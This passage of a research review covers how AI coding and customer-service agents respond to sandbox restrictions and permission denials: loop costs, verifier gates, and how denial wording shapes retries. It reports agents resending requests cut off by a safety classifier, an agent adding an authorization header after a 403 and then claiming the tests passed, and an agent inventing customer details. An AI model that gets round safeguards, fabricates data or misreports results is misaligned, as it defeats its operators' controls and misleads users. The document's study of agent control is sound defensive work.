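| Grok 4.5 | Grok Build | 82.0% → 74.9% | $46.20 → $123.49 |

The increase in spending seems to depend on the model. Under the strict policy, Grok 4.5 cost about twice as much in Codex and 2.7 times as much in Grok Build, while Luna's cost rose by 16% in one harness and fell by 20% in the other. Grok's success fell by only 7.1 points in Grok Build but by 13.9 in Codex, so the model alone cannot explain the smaller loss.

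It can't be attributed to Grok Build alone either. Luna lost about a quarter of its successes in both harnesses, and before any restriction applied, it solved fewer than half as many tasks in Grok Build as in Codex. Changing the harness changes the prompt, the tools and the interface together, so the swap partly measures how poorly a model works with tools it doesn't usually use. Two models are also too few to say how the other ten would divide.

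*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reports that the cost per finished software feature varied about 2.5-fold between harnesses when the model, feature and review process stayed the same.

### How far to trust the numbers

All the evidence comes from one benchmark, with three trials for each combination of bundle, task and level. A bundle's success rate at one level could vary by several points between repetitions (the largest standard deviation was 4.8), so the order of the bundles between Grok (7.1 points) and Claude Sonnet 5 (18.3) is unreliable, though the gap between those two is probably real. Davidovich and colleagues describe the results as a spread rather than a ranking. They ran the models only at high reasoning effort. The strict level changes the network, the disk and the privileges together, so we can't tell how much of its added cost came from the proxy.

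The record of blocked actions is also incomplete, because long transcripts exceeded the storage limit and were left out of the count. Grok 4.5, the bundle with the largest cost increase, had a complete record for only 213 of its 801 runs. The missing runs may be the most useful ones for studying repetition.

The model providers' safety classifiers also intervened in 98 runs and ended 73 of them, mostly on tasks that resembled hacking or protein design. This happened about equally often at the control and strict levels and lowered no bundle's control success by more than 2.2 points, so it hardly affects the comparison. When OpenAI's classifier cut off a request, Codex resent it, and 25 of the 43 affected runs continued to the end.

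All four authors work for Accomplish AI, the company that paid for the experiment. They have released the code, so others can rerun it.

### The price of a loop

The proxy in Boundary-Bench counted web requests, many of which never reached the model. A loop of tool calls uses more tokens than a loop of requests that don't reach the model, because the model re-reads the whole transcript before it writes each call.

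Suppose the transcript holds C tokens when the agent writes the call that gets refused, and that the call and its refusal together add d tokens. The first attempt reads C tokens, the second C + d, the third C + 2d, and the nth C + (n − 1)d. Added up, n blocked calls read

nC + d × n(n − 1)/2 tokens.

If a coding agent with 40,000 tokens of context sends a refused call ten times, and each call and its refusal add 300 tokens, the agent reads 413,500 tokens. The original context accounts for 10 × 40,000 = 400,000 of these, and the earlier calls and refusals account for 300 × 45 = 13,500. An agent that moved on after the first refusal would have read 40,000 tokens on the refused call.

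Almost all of the tokens a loop uses are old context resent with each call, so the same loop uses many more tokens late in a session than early. The tokens added by the loop itself catch up with the old context only after about 270 calls. The length of the refusal hardly matters. A message that is 100 tokens longer adds 4,500 tokens over the ten calls, but it saves more than 40,000 if it prevents even one retry.

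Prompt caching changes the price of this reading but not the amount. The provider stores its processing of the beginning of a prompt and charges less when the next request starts with exactly the same text. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* and OpenAI's guide to the same feature give the same standard rates for current models, 1.25 times the normal input price to store new text and 0.1 times to read it back. Some models have lower reading rates. Reading costs 0.05 times the normal price on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models and, according to Anthropic's newer price list, on Claude Opus 5.5. On Claude Fable 5.1 it costs 0.025 times.

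If the 40,000 tokens are already in the cache when the loop starts, the ten calls read 410,800 tokens from the cache and store 2,700 new ones. In the equivalent of full-price input tokens:

| Price of cached reading | Cost of the ten-call loop |
|---|---|
| No caching | 413,500 |
| 0.1 × input price | 44,455 |
| 0.05 × input price | 23,915 |
| 0.025 × input price | 13,645 |

On Claude Opus 5, at $5 per million input tokens, caching cuts the cost of the loop from $2.07 to $0.22. The discount doesn't apply to output tokens, so they become a larger share of the bill. If 200 of each 300 tokens are output, priced at five times the input rate, they cost as much as 10,000 input tokens, which is about 2% of the bill without caching and 18% at the 0.1 rate. The share would be higher for a model that reasons at length before each repeat.

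*TraceLab* (2026) analysed real sessions with coding agents and found that re-read context made up 59.5% of the cost, even at about a tenth of the normal price, while the models' output made up only 11.2%. The average step cost $0.11, so ten wasted steps would cost about $1.10, more than the median session's total of $0.61.

The discount applies only if the beginning of the prompt stays the same and the next request arrives in time, and a denial can interfere with both conditions. Anthropic's cache lasts five minutes by default, counted from the start of the last request that used it. If an agent asks for permission and the user answers after six minutes, the next call must store all 40,000 tokens again, at a cost equal to 50,000 full-price tokens, which is more than the whole ten-call loop costs at the 0.1 rate. Asking can still be better than looping, because the user's answer may let the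 agent finish the job. If slow answers are likely, the harness can use a one-hour cache, which costs twice the input price to fill. OpenAI's newer models keep cached text for at least 30 minutes.

A harness can also break the cache by reacting to the denial. If it removes a forbidden tool from the agent's list after repeated refusals, the changed tool definitions invalidate everything stored at Anthropic, and the same 50,000-token charge follows. OpenAI provides a setting that restricts which tools the model may call without changing the list. Summarising a transcript full of refusals has a similar effect to removing a tool, because the new summary matches nothing in the cache. Cutting material can also raise the bill in another way. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool output raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra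 turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

Caching saves less time than money. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with and without caching, as they used web search to research questions. With the best setting for each model, caching cut the cost by 41% to 80%, but shortened the wait for the first token of a reply by only 6% to 31%. One setting made GPT-4o slower. Ten denied calls still take ten round trips, and that time counts against the limit in timed tasks like those in Terminal-Bench.

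### The cost of a gate that checks every step

In Boundary-Bench, the operating system did the checking, which added almost no overhead. When a language model does the checking, every approval adds overhead too. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured that overhead on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop.

The experiment compared a plain agent, which runs each tool call as soon as it writes one, with two versions that split the work into roles. In these, a planner chooses the next step, an actor writes the tool call, and a verifier approves or rejects it. The same model plays all three roles. A rejection goes back to the actor with a reason, and the actor may try up to three times, after which the harness runs the last proposal anyway. The split versions differ only in whether the verifier receives the company's rules. The experiment covered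 2,970 episodes with two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The table compares the plain agent with the version whose verifier had the rules.

| Model and domain | Model calls per episode | Tokens per episode | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 11.6 → 25.0 (2.2×) | 32,500 → 90,100 (2.8×) | 22.7% → 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 13.1 → 26.3 (2.0×) | 32,100 → 83,300 (2.6×) | 21.2% → 21.5% |
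| GLM-4-9B, airline | 18.0 → 29.7 (1.7×) | 58,300 → 128,700 (2.2×) | 28.7% → 25.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 18.4 → 29.7 (1.6×) | 52,900 → 107,700 (2.0×) | 4.9% → 5.5% |

Tokens grew faster than calls, which is consistent with the loop formula if later calls reread the extra messages in the transcript. Sah and colleagues counted raw tokens without a caching discount, so a real bill could rise by less.

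The gate at least doubled token use and hardly changed how many tasks the agents completed. It was meant to make completions safer, but the share of tasks completed without breaking a rule stayed under 6% in every setting, mostly because the models invented customer or order numbers. In one case, the simulated customer was reluctant to share her details, so the plain agent looked up "John Doe", postcode 12345, and the shop's system accepted it.

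Denials caused only a small part of the extra calls. Sah and colleagues recorded 2,414 runs of consecutive rejections over 1,980 gated episodes, and more than 95% of those runs were a single rejection. If each rejection adds two calls, a new proposal and a new check, then rejections account for two or three of the eleven to fourteen calls that the gate added per episode. Planning and checking account for the rest, and the operator pays for them even in an episode where the verifier rejects nothing.

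Rejections alone lowered success modestly, from 21.3% in episodes with neither a rejection nor a tool error to 18.7%. Success was 13.1% in episodes with only tool errors and 7.7% in episodes with both. Sah and colleagues suggest that agents cope worse with a rejection after spending turns on tool errors. Harder tasks may also lead to more rejections and more tool errors.

They also write that in nearly 85% of interventions the agent failed to find a safe alternative and entered a loop or stalled. This seems inconsistent with their own count, in which only 28 episodes contained three rejections in a row and the verifier accepted the next proposal in most other cases. The 85% figure seems to cover episodes that failed for any reason, rather than only those in which the agent kept sending the refused call.

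The 26% token increase in Boundary-Bench and the verifier's 100% to 180% increase measure different things. The 26% is the extra tokens large models used to work around restrictions in passing runs, where the checks themselves used no tokens. The 100% to 180% comes mainly from the checking, averaged over all episodes by small models, which seldom succeeded anyway. Davidovich and colleagues cite another result in the higher range, in which CaMeL, a 2025 system that enforces a fixed security policy by strict rules, used 2.8 times the tokens and lost several points of success.

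*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for controlling agents, found no independent replication of the verifier tax and rated the certainty of the evidence "Very Low". Sah and colleagues warn that much larger models may recover from rejections differently, and suggest pairing a small actor with a larger verifier to reduce the overhead.

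## Why agents repeat the call that was refused

A rule check gives the same answer to the same call until something else changes, so an agent that immediately resends a refused call wastes a step. In *Feedback That Backfires* (August 2026), Esmail Gumaan argues that the transcript encourages the repeat. The harness keeps the failed call there word for word, next to the error message, and language models tend to reproduce text that is already in their context.

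Gumaan measured this tendency to copy in very small models, and most of the errors were ordinary mistakes such as a misspelled argument. Experiments on larger models suggest other causes as well, so copying looks like a good explanation for the smallest agents and at most a partial one for the rest.

### Corrective gain

Suppose an agent is partway through a task. Let C be the transcript so far, a a call that is going to fail, and e the error message that comes back. Then π(a | C) is the probability that the model writes exactly the call a after reading C. Corrective gain, written G, compares this probability before the attempt with the probability once the failure is on record:

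G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C + a + e)

The plus sign means that the harness adds text to the end of the transcript. The logarithms are natural, so G is in nats, and one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. A model writes a call one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so the log-probability of the whole call is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. G is positive when the record makes the failed call less likely, as a correction should, and negative when the record makes it more likely, which Gumaan calls feedback inversion.

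A negative G could come from the call's text or from the error message, and the harness adds both at once. Gumaan separated them by swapping the reply. One version of the transcript paired the failed call with a neutral reply n, "Call recorded.", which gives no hint whether the call worked. The change in log-probability then splits into two terms:

copying term = log π(a | C + a + n) − log π(a | C)

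meaning term = log π(a | C + a + e) − log π(a | C + a + n)

The copying term captures the effect of putting the call's text into the transcript with an uninformative reply. The meaning term captures the effect of changing that reply to the error message, with the call's text present both times. Adding the two cancels log π(a | C + a + n) and leaves −G:

−G = copying term + meaning term

The meaning term would be zero for a model that ignored error messages, and negative enough to outweigh the copying term for a model that understood and acted on them. For SmolLM2-1.7B, the largest model in the experiment, the copying term was 11.67 nats and the meaning term 2.24, so G was −13.91. The error message pushed the model slightly toward repeating the call, perhaps because the explanation of the mistake named the tool and its argument again.

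The neutral reply, "Call recorded.", could be read as mildly good news, so Gumaan repeated the split with a reply that reported success, built from the failed call's own arguments. The copying term for the same model was then 12.92 nats, so the choice of neutral reply hardly matters.

### What the small models did

The experiment tested six instruction-tuned models from four families, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Most of the tests used ToolShed, a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, calendars and messages. Gumaan made each failing call by breaking the correct one in one of eight ways, such as dropping a required argument or writing "September 19, 2026" instead of 2026-09-19, the format the tool needed. He gave every model the same broken calls because, if each model had made its own mistakes, the larger ones would have faced rarer and harder cases,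 and the comparison by size would have meant little.

G was negative for all six models and for at least 90% of the test items in each. It averaged −17.38 nats per call, or −1.03 per token, which multiplies the odds of each token by 2.8. The copying term made up 83% of the total.

Two other measures are easier to interpret. The first is the failed call's share of the combined probability of four possible next calls (the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones). The second is whether greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, would reproduce the failed call exactly. Greedy decoding never did so before the attempt.

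| Model | Parameters | G per token (nats) | Failed call's share of four candidates, before → after | Exact greedy repeats after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.14 billion | −1.21 | 0.14 → 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.36 billion | −0.93 | 0.12 → 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.49 billion | −0.94 | 0.01 → 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.60 billion | −1.47 | 0.01 → 0.30 | 0% |
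| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | −0.92 | 0.01 → 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.71 billion | −0.71 | 0.05 → 0.48 | 27% |
| Average | | −1.03 | 0.06 → 0.54 | 19% |

Model families differed in ways the averages don't show. Nearly all of the exact repeats came from the three SmolLM2 models, and two of the other three never repeated the failed call under greedy decoding. A share of 0.54 among four candidates is not the probability that the model would write the failed call, since it could write something outside the four.

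Copying raises the probability of any call that resembles the failed one, including the correct call, which usually differs by a single name or value. The correct call became more likely by 4.30 nats on average, but the gap between the two calls shifted by 13.12 nats in favor of the failed one.

In a second environment, three of the models repaired short Python programs that Gumaan had broken with a single edit, reading the interpreter's real error output. G was again close to −1 nat per token. Here the meaning term was slightly negative, so the error output steered the models away from the broken program, but the copying term was typically about 61 times as large.

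Gumaan also varied the error message in ToolShed. Neither a bare category name nor a long explanation naming the correct argument measurably changed the chance of a repeat. Quoting the failed call in the error message raised the log-probability of repeating it by 0.71 nats. Two failures of the same call raised it by 3.33 nats and three by 4.03, so an agent becomes more likely to repeat a call as its failures accumulate.

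### Four changes to the transcript

If the call's text does the damage, changing the text or blocking it should help more than rewording the message. Gumaan tested four remedies:

- The harness replaces the failed call with a generated description, for example a line stating that a create_event call failed because an argument was badly formatted. The runtime already knows the error type, so this needs no extra model call.
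- The harness bans the failed string at decoding. When the model has written everything except the last token of a call that already failed, the software sets that token's probability to zero. A corrected call that starts the same way remains possible.
- The system prompt tells the model not to repeat a call that has already failed.
- The harness deletes the failed attempt, so the model starts again from a clean transcript.

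Measured in log-probability, the generated description reduced the effect by 13.22 nats, or 76%. The line "attempt 1 failed", which gave no diagnosis, reduced it at least as much, suggesting that the benefit came from the missing text. The instruction changed the log-probability by 0.07 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 ToolShed tasks, using greedy decoding and allowing up to six steps per task. A run counts as a loop here if the agent used all its steps and repeated an action.

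| What the harness did | Tasks solved | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier failure | Runs ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and its error (standard) | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Replaced the call with a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Banned the failed string | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Added a "do not repeat" instruction | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Deleted the attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |
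| Used the description and the ban together | 33% | 7% | 4% |

With 24 tasks and one model, only the large differences are reliable. The drop from the ban and the rise from deletion are clear of the noise. The drop from the description is borderline, and the instruction had no reliable effect on repeats. The instruction did raise the number of tasks solved, for reasons Gumaan does not claim to know. (A later passage of the paper states that the description raised task success and that the instruction increased repeats, which contradicts the results table.)

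Stopping the repeats didn't help this agent finish its work. In 18% of its actions it wrote prose where the harness expected a call, and no change to the transcript fixes that. The ban also allowed near-copies. In one run, the standard agent sent the same faulty file-writing call five times. With the ban, the agent sent the call once, then kept resending it with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument.

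Unlike a call with misspelled arguments, a conditionally denied call is one the agent should resend unchanged once it has met the requirement. A permanent ban would block that call, and a description would hide the exact arguments that a customer had approved. A harness that used either remedy would need to lift the ban or restore the original call once the requirement was met.

### Why deleting the attempt backfires

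Deleting an attempt restores the transcript to exactly what it was before, so greedy decoding produces the same call again. This is why exact repeats rose from 31% to 80%. The 80% is close to the measure's maximum, since an agent that succeeds on its first step and then sends the same failing call five times scores four repeats out of five failures. With random sampling, the agent would sometimes make a different call, but it would still usually repeat a call to which the model assigns a high probability.

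By the same two figures, this agent repeated its failed calls much less often with the standard record than without it, although the same model's corrective gain was negative. The results differ because Gumaan planted the failing calls used to measure the gain, whereas the agent chose its own in the free runs. A probability cannot exceed 1, so G can never fall below log π(a | C). If a model gives a call a 50% chance before the attempt, G cannot be lower than log 0.5, or −0.69. An average of −17.38 is possible only because the models would almost never have written the planted calls unprompted. It implies a typical starting probability below one in 35 million.

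The agent itself chose the call that was refused, so the call was already a likely next step, and the goal still makes it likely after the refusal. The copy of the call in the transcript makes a repeat more likely and the refusal message makes it less likely, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Corrective gain on planted calls measures how strong copying can be, but not how often an agent will resend a call it chose itself.

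The same caution applies to the one planted mistake that resembled a denial, a file write redirected to a read-only system file. These permission errors had the most negative gains of any error type, between −30 and −52 nats in the five models tested on them. A write to a system file unrelated to the task was presumably very unlikely initially, so its probability had the most room to rise.

In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a model is more likely to repeat a successful call when the record of that call is missing. They took 300 transcripts of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, working through CodeGym, a set of tasks that need many tool calls. Each transcript stopped just before the model's next action. One version kept the most recent call and its result, and the other removed both. They sampled the next action eight times from each version.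 The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

Harnesses routinely remove records of earlier calls, including denials, when they summarise long sessions. Chen and colleagues count a run as looping if the agent repeats an earlier call and gets the same result even once. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history and in 57.3% when the harness summarised anything beyond 4,096 tokens. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, looped 2.9 times as often in runs with summarising. An agent may therefore retry a refused call because the summary left out the denial. A harness can reduce this risk by including denials in the summary.

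Keeping the record isn't enough by itself, as the 29.0% shows. Refusing duplicate calls didn't make the model less likely to propose them either. When Chen and colleagues added a blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result, Qwen3-8B proposed an already completed call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker.

### Retrying a whole task after a failed attempt

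Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, recommends the remedy that did worst in Gumaan's test. Yang's subject is context contamination, meaning that a failed attempt stays in the context and makes the next attempt worse. The unit is a whole task of T tool calls, and the agent succeeds only if every call does. On the first attempt each call fails with probability ε₀. On later attempts, with the earlier failure still in the context, each call fails with a higher probability ε₁. The chance of completing an attempt is then p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T the first time and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T afterwards, and the chance of succeeding within K attempts is

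P(K) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K − 1)

Yang fitted this model to published results for Verdent, a coding agent, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Verdent fixed 76.1% of the bugs on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the three attempts had been independent, it would have fixed 1 − 0.239³ = 98.6%. Fitting the model to the 81.2% gives each retry an 11.3% chance of success (p₁). Assuming eight calls per attempt, the failure rate per call rises from 3.4% on the first attempt to 23.9% on a retry, or 7.1 times. In this model, clearing the context before each retry would raise the share fixed within three attempts to 98.6%.

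The formula fits Verdent's results almost exactly, but a close fit was almost guaranteed, because Yang chose p₁ to match the one figure the formula had to explain. Any other reason for later attempts to fail would produce the same fit, for example that the bugs left over after the first attempt are the hard ones. Yang's own comparison data suggest this explanation. The coding agent USEagent, which started each retry from a fresh context, solved 33.2% of its tasks on the first attempt and 49.5% within five, although independent attempts would have reached 86.7%. Fitting Yang's formula to those retries gives a success rate of about 7% for later attempts, even though earlier failures had not contaminated their context. Yang treats this shortfall as a separate problem, but it isn't possible to tell from the Verdent figures how much of Verdent's shortfall has the same cause.

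The model also assumes that a clean restart gives the agent a new, independent chance. That is partly reasonable for a whole task, since an agent that starts over may take a different route. But if a rule has refused a single call, the restarted agent is likely to choose the same call, and the rule will refuse it again. Clearing the context after a denial makes sense only if the harness also adds something that steers the agent away from that call, such as a line recording what the rule forbids.

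### Larger models

Gumaan's larger models copied less than smaller ones in the same family, but the largest model tested had only 1.7 billion parameters. On a straight-line fit, G reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters. Gumaan does not treat this as a forecast, because leaving out one model at a time moves the estimate between 20 and 79 billion.

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on scenarios that each contained one failed call. The right response was to repeat the call after a temporary failure, correct the arguments after a fixable mistake, and stop and tell the user after an unrecoverable error, such as a permission denial. In an exploratory analysis, corrective gain on the paper's own items had the opposite sign, at +0.45 nats per token for the smaller group of models and +0.52 for the larger. Feedback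 inversion appeared in about 12% of items.

Model size and the choice of items may each explain part of the reversal. In the scenarios with temporary failures, the failed call was the correct one, so it was presumably likely from the start, which left little room for a negative G. Testing the larger models on Gumaan's planted mistakes would separate the two explanations.

The models' actions fit the positive sign. In the standard transcript, seven of eight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters stopped after all 60 unrecoverable errors. Their usual mistake was not retrying when they should have, as they repeated a call after only 0% to 42% of temporary failures.

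The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which sent the call again after 98% of temporary failures and stopped after only 2% of unrecoverable ones. Copying does not explain this well, because more failed calls in the transcript should have led to more repeats. Instead, the model stopped in 41 of 60 cases with two failed calls and in 58 of 60 with three. When Woo and colleagues replaced the failed exchange with a note describing it in the user's message, the model never stopped, even with the sentence "Do not call any tool again." When they kept the failed exchange and put a new user message after it, the model stopped in 59 of 60 cases. They conclude that for this model the structure of the conversation matters more than its content.

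Removing the exchange also hurt Llama-3.3-70B. The model stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors with the standard transcript, 2% when a note and a sentence of guidance replaced the exchange, and 100% when the exchange stayed and the same text followed in a new user turn. This doesn't directly test Gumaan's generated description, because the note gave the failed call's name and arguments. It does show that developers should test the change before dropping the original record from a larger model's transcript.

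Single-call scenarios probably understate how often these models retry. Woo and colleagues also ran Qwen Code, a coding agent, on six small tasks in which a data service refused every request with a 403 error and a message that a token was required. Qwen3-8B made 7.7 requests per run and Qwen3-32B made 3.8, although both models had stopped every time in the single-call scenarios. Some of these requests may have been modified rather than repeated exactly, since one agent's closing message claimed that the tests passed after it added an authorization header. When the researchers kept the failed exchange and added a note in a new user turn, the agents made one request per run and reported the problem every time.

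### Does the agent take the refusal for a temporary fault?

A competing explanation is that the model reads the message but mistakes the refusal for a temporary fault, so it tries again. A denial that gives no reason makes this mistake easy, because "Call not executed." could describe an outage as well as a ban.

Woo and colleagues showed that a belief of this kind can drive retries. When they added a sentence to the error saying that the failure was temporary and a retry should succeed, the share of calls repeated rose from 30% to 97% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 33% to 100% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but only from 0% to 8% for Qwen3-8B. Wording also mattered in the customer-service runs of Sankar and colleagues, where blocked calls fell from 983 to 719 when the denials included an explanation.

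Gumaan's small models fit this explanation poorly. An agent that treated a failure as temporary would resend the call after an error message but have no reason to resend it after a success message. In five of the six models, however, the log-probability of repeating the call differed by less than one nat between the two messages. Only Qwen2.5-0.5B was clearly more likely to repeat the call after the error, by 2.9 nats.

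An agent may also repeat a call because nothing in its context has changed. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) had a model work on a mechanical puzzle in which a failed move changed nothing. They suggest that seeing the same state again gives the model no new signal to try a different action. A bare denial is similar because the agent gets the same few words each time.

Copying is the better-supported explanation for repeated calls in models below about two billion parameters. In larger models, how the model interprets the error and how the conversation is laid out seem to matter more. None of these experiments tested a frontier model against a real permission system, so the best evidence about the agents most people deploy is probably in those agents' logs.

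### What a log can show

Copying the earlier call and retrying in case a fault has cleared both produce an identical call, so counting verbatim retries can't distinguish the two explanations, but other features of the log differ between them.

| What to look for | If the model is copying | If the model takes the denial for a temporary fault |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats of calls that succeeded | Also common | Rare |
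| Repeats by type of error | Similar for every type | More after a 503 or a bare refusal than after "read-only file system" |
| Time before the retry | None | The agent may wait, or check whether the service is up |
| Chance of another repeat after each refusal | Rises | Falls |
| Text the agent writes before the retry | No mention of the earlier refusal | Mentions an outage, a glitch or trying again |
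| Arguments of altered retries | May contain pasted pieces of the error message | Unchanged |

An agent that retries because the fault may be temporary should quickly become less likely to retry as refusals accumulate. Suppose that after the first refusal the agent considers a temporary fault as likely as a ban, and that a temporary fault would also make a retry fail with probability 0.2. After a second refusal, the probability that the fault is temporary drops to (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 17%. After a third, it is about 4%. An agent that sends the call a sixth time can't be reasoning this way unless it expects a long outage.

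In pooled logs, the repeat rate can appear to rise as refusals accumulate even if it stays constant within every run, because the runs that reach a fifth refusal come mostly from the agents or tasks most prone to repetition. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) avoids this by having the agents under test continue from transcripts in which an agent has repeated an action three or six times. Its labels also separate agents that mention the repetition in their reasoning when they change course from those that don't. The written reasoning is useful evidence, but it may leave out what drove the choice.

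Package installers, rather than the model, may have sent many of the repeated requests in Boundary-Bench. A log of network requests is therefore evidence about the model only after someone has matched the requests to the model's own calls.

Someone with access to the model can run a more decisive test by replaying the log. The tester cuts the transcript just after the refusal, makes two altered copies, and samples the next action several times from each of the three versions. The first copy replaces the refused call with a line saying only that an attempt failed. The second keeps the call and adds that the rule is permanent and no retry will pass. Fewer repeats from the first copy than from the original suggest that the model was copying its earlier call. Fewer repeats from the second suggest that it mistakenly believed the refusal was temporary. If the first copy produces more repeats than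 the original, the model is choosing the call afresh because the task still seems to need it, and seeing the refused call in the transcript had made a repeat less likely.

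## Writing the denial message

The harness developer chooses the message an agent reads after a refusal, and that message is easy to change. Several experiments have compared different wordings of the same refusal. The wording made a large difference in some and almost none in others, depending on the model and on whether the agent could do anything about the refusal.

### The parts of a message

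A denial message can contain four pieces of information, each meant to prevent a different mistake. The examples below are for an airline agent that tries to cancel a booking without looking it up first.

| Part | Example | Mistake it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The fact of refusal | "A rule refused this cancellation. The booking is unchanged." | Treating the refusal as an outage, or assuming that part of the call took effect |
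| The rule | "Agents must look up a booking before cancelling it." | Trying the same thing with other arguments or another tool |
| The missing requirement | "There is no lookup of this booking on record." | Giving up on something the agent could still do |
| The next step | "Look up the booking, then send the cancellation again." | Guessing how to meet the requirement |

A rule is easy to confuse with the requirement the agent failed to meet. If a rule has five conditions, an agent that sees only the rule still has to work out which one it failed.

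Existing systems combine these parts in different ways. LeanGuard, Sankar and colleagues' rule engine, can return the identifiers of the failed rules with the supporting evidence, plus a plain-language hint such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". The policy determines the identifiers and evidence, but nothing verifies the hint. *MetaPermit* (2026) describes an access-control system that returns each denial as a tool result containing an obligation specific to the rule. One of its rules blocks a bank transfer if the user's request doesn't support the recipient or amount, but the agent can still use the same tool for the refund the user asked for. A message for that rule should name the unsupported argument, or the agent may conclude that it can't make any transfers.

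*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives a sample denial message for a blocked email. The message includes the reason for the block, which is that the email would leak sensitive data under the influence of untrusted input, and the suggestion "Do not send email to external addresses." It is meant to make the agent stop or take a different approach instead of retrying.

### A bare denial against a rule and a hint

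Sankar and colleagues ran the most direct test of denial messages. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted the 278 customer-service tasks of τ²-bench (114 retail, 50 airline and 114 telecom), with another model playing the customer. One version of the denial stated only that the call had not run, and the other also included the rules the call had failed and the hint.

Blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. Recoveries, in which the agent met the requirement and the denied action then went through, rose from 34 to 48, or from 5.5% to 9.1% of denied actions (p = 0.02). The number of blocked calls per recovery fell from about 29 to 15.

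| Model | Blocked calls, bare → hint | Recoveries | Blocked calls per recovery | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 426 → 383 | 5 → 5 | 85 → 77 | 41.4% → 45.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 271 → 144 | 8 → 13 | 34 → 11 | 66.9% → 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 91 → 62 | 9 → 12 | 10 → 5 | 79.5% → 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88 → 57 | 9 → 8 | 10 → 7 | 80.9% → 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 107 → 73 | 3 → 10 | 36 → 7 | 75.9% → 71.2% |
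| All five | 983 → 719 | 34 → 48 | 29 → 15 | 68.9% → 70.9% |

The 2-billion-parameter model accounts for almost half of the drop in blocked calls, and the hint did not help the smallest model recover more actions. Overall, the share of denials followed by the same call and another refusal fell from 30% to 22%, but it stayed at 22% for the smallest model.

The overall rise in tasks solved was not significant (p = 0.13), and little of it can have come from the hint. Agents solved about 73% of the tasks in which they recovered a denied action with the hint, and about 35% of those in which they received a denial and recovered nothing. At those rates, fourteen more recoveries would add about 14 × (0.73 − 0.35) ≈ 5 solved tasks, but the total rose by about 28. The smallest model gained 3.9 points with no extra recoveries. Most of the rise is probably chance, since each model attempted each task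 only once per version and the simulated customer's replies varied.

The same goes for the largest model's loss of 4.7 points (p = 0.16). It solved 43 tasks with bare denials that it failed in the version with hints. In 35 of those failures, the agent never received a denial, so the hint can't have caused them.

Agents with no rule engine solved 72.7% of the tasks. Enforcement with bare denials lowered that rate by 3.8 percentage points, a statistically significant drop, and enforcement with hints lowered it by 1.8 points, which was not significant. Another worry about hints is that an agent may use them to get around the policy. A language-model judge found broken rules in 5.6% of episodes with bare denials and 6.5% with hints, a difference well within random variation.

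The experiment doesn't show which part of the message helped, because every message in the second version contained both the rule and the hint.

A rule engine could also give the agent a call that would pass. Sankar and colleagues replayed LeanGuard's denials and searched for small edits that the policy would allow. They found one for 88 of the 252 denials caused by argument values, and the search took a median of 2 milliseconds per denial. The agents never saw these edits, but in 22 of the 88 cases the agent later found the same fix by itself. It solved the task in 16 of those 22 cases, compared with 7 of the other 66. Agents that find the fix may be more capable, so this doesn't show that supplying it would help as much.

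### Listing every unmet requirement

A denial message can give a true reason and still lead to a second denial if other reasons also apply. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studies this problem in explanations that language models write for people. In one example, a family applying for public housing has assets above the limit and already has a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. A model correctly explained that the assets were too high, but if the family reduces them and reapplies, it will be refused again because of the home.

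Arunkumar treats each reason as a minimal set of facts that forces the denial by itself. A fix works only if it changes at least one fact in every such set. The housing family's two reasons share no fact, so fixing one leaves the other in place. If two rules refuse a request because the user lacks the same role, granting that role satisfies both, so the denial message needs to name only one of the reasons.

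Shared facts were rare. Arunkumar examined seven sets of rules from software access control and American benefit programmes. In six of them, at least 95% of denials with two or more reasons could not be reversed by addressing only one. Twenty language models wrote explanations for a sample of denials with several reasons. Of the 17,859 explanations that covered one true reason completely, 37% would have left a person who followed them still denied. The strongest commercial models gave advice that could work in 92% to 99% of cases. Asking for every rule that caused the denial helped all the open models that had room to improve.

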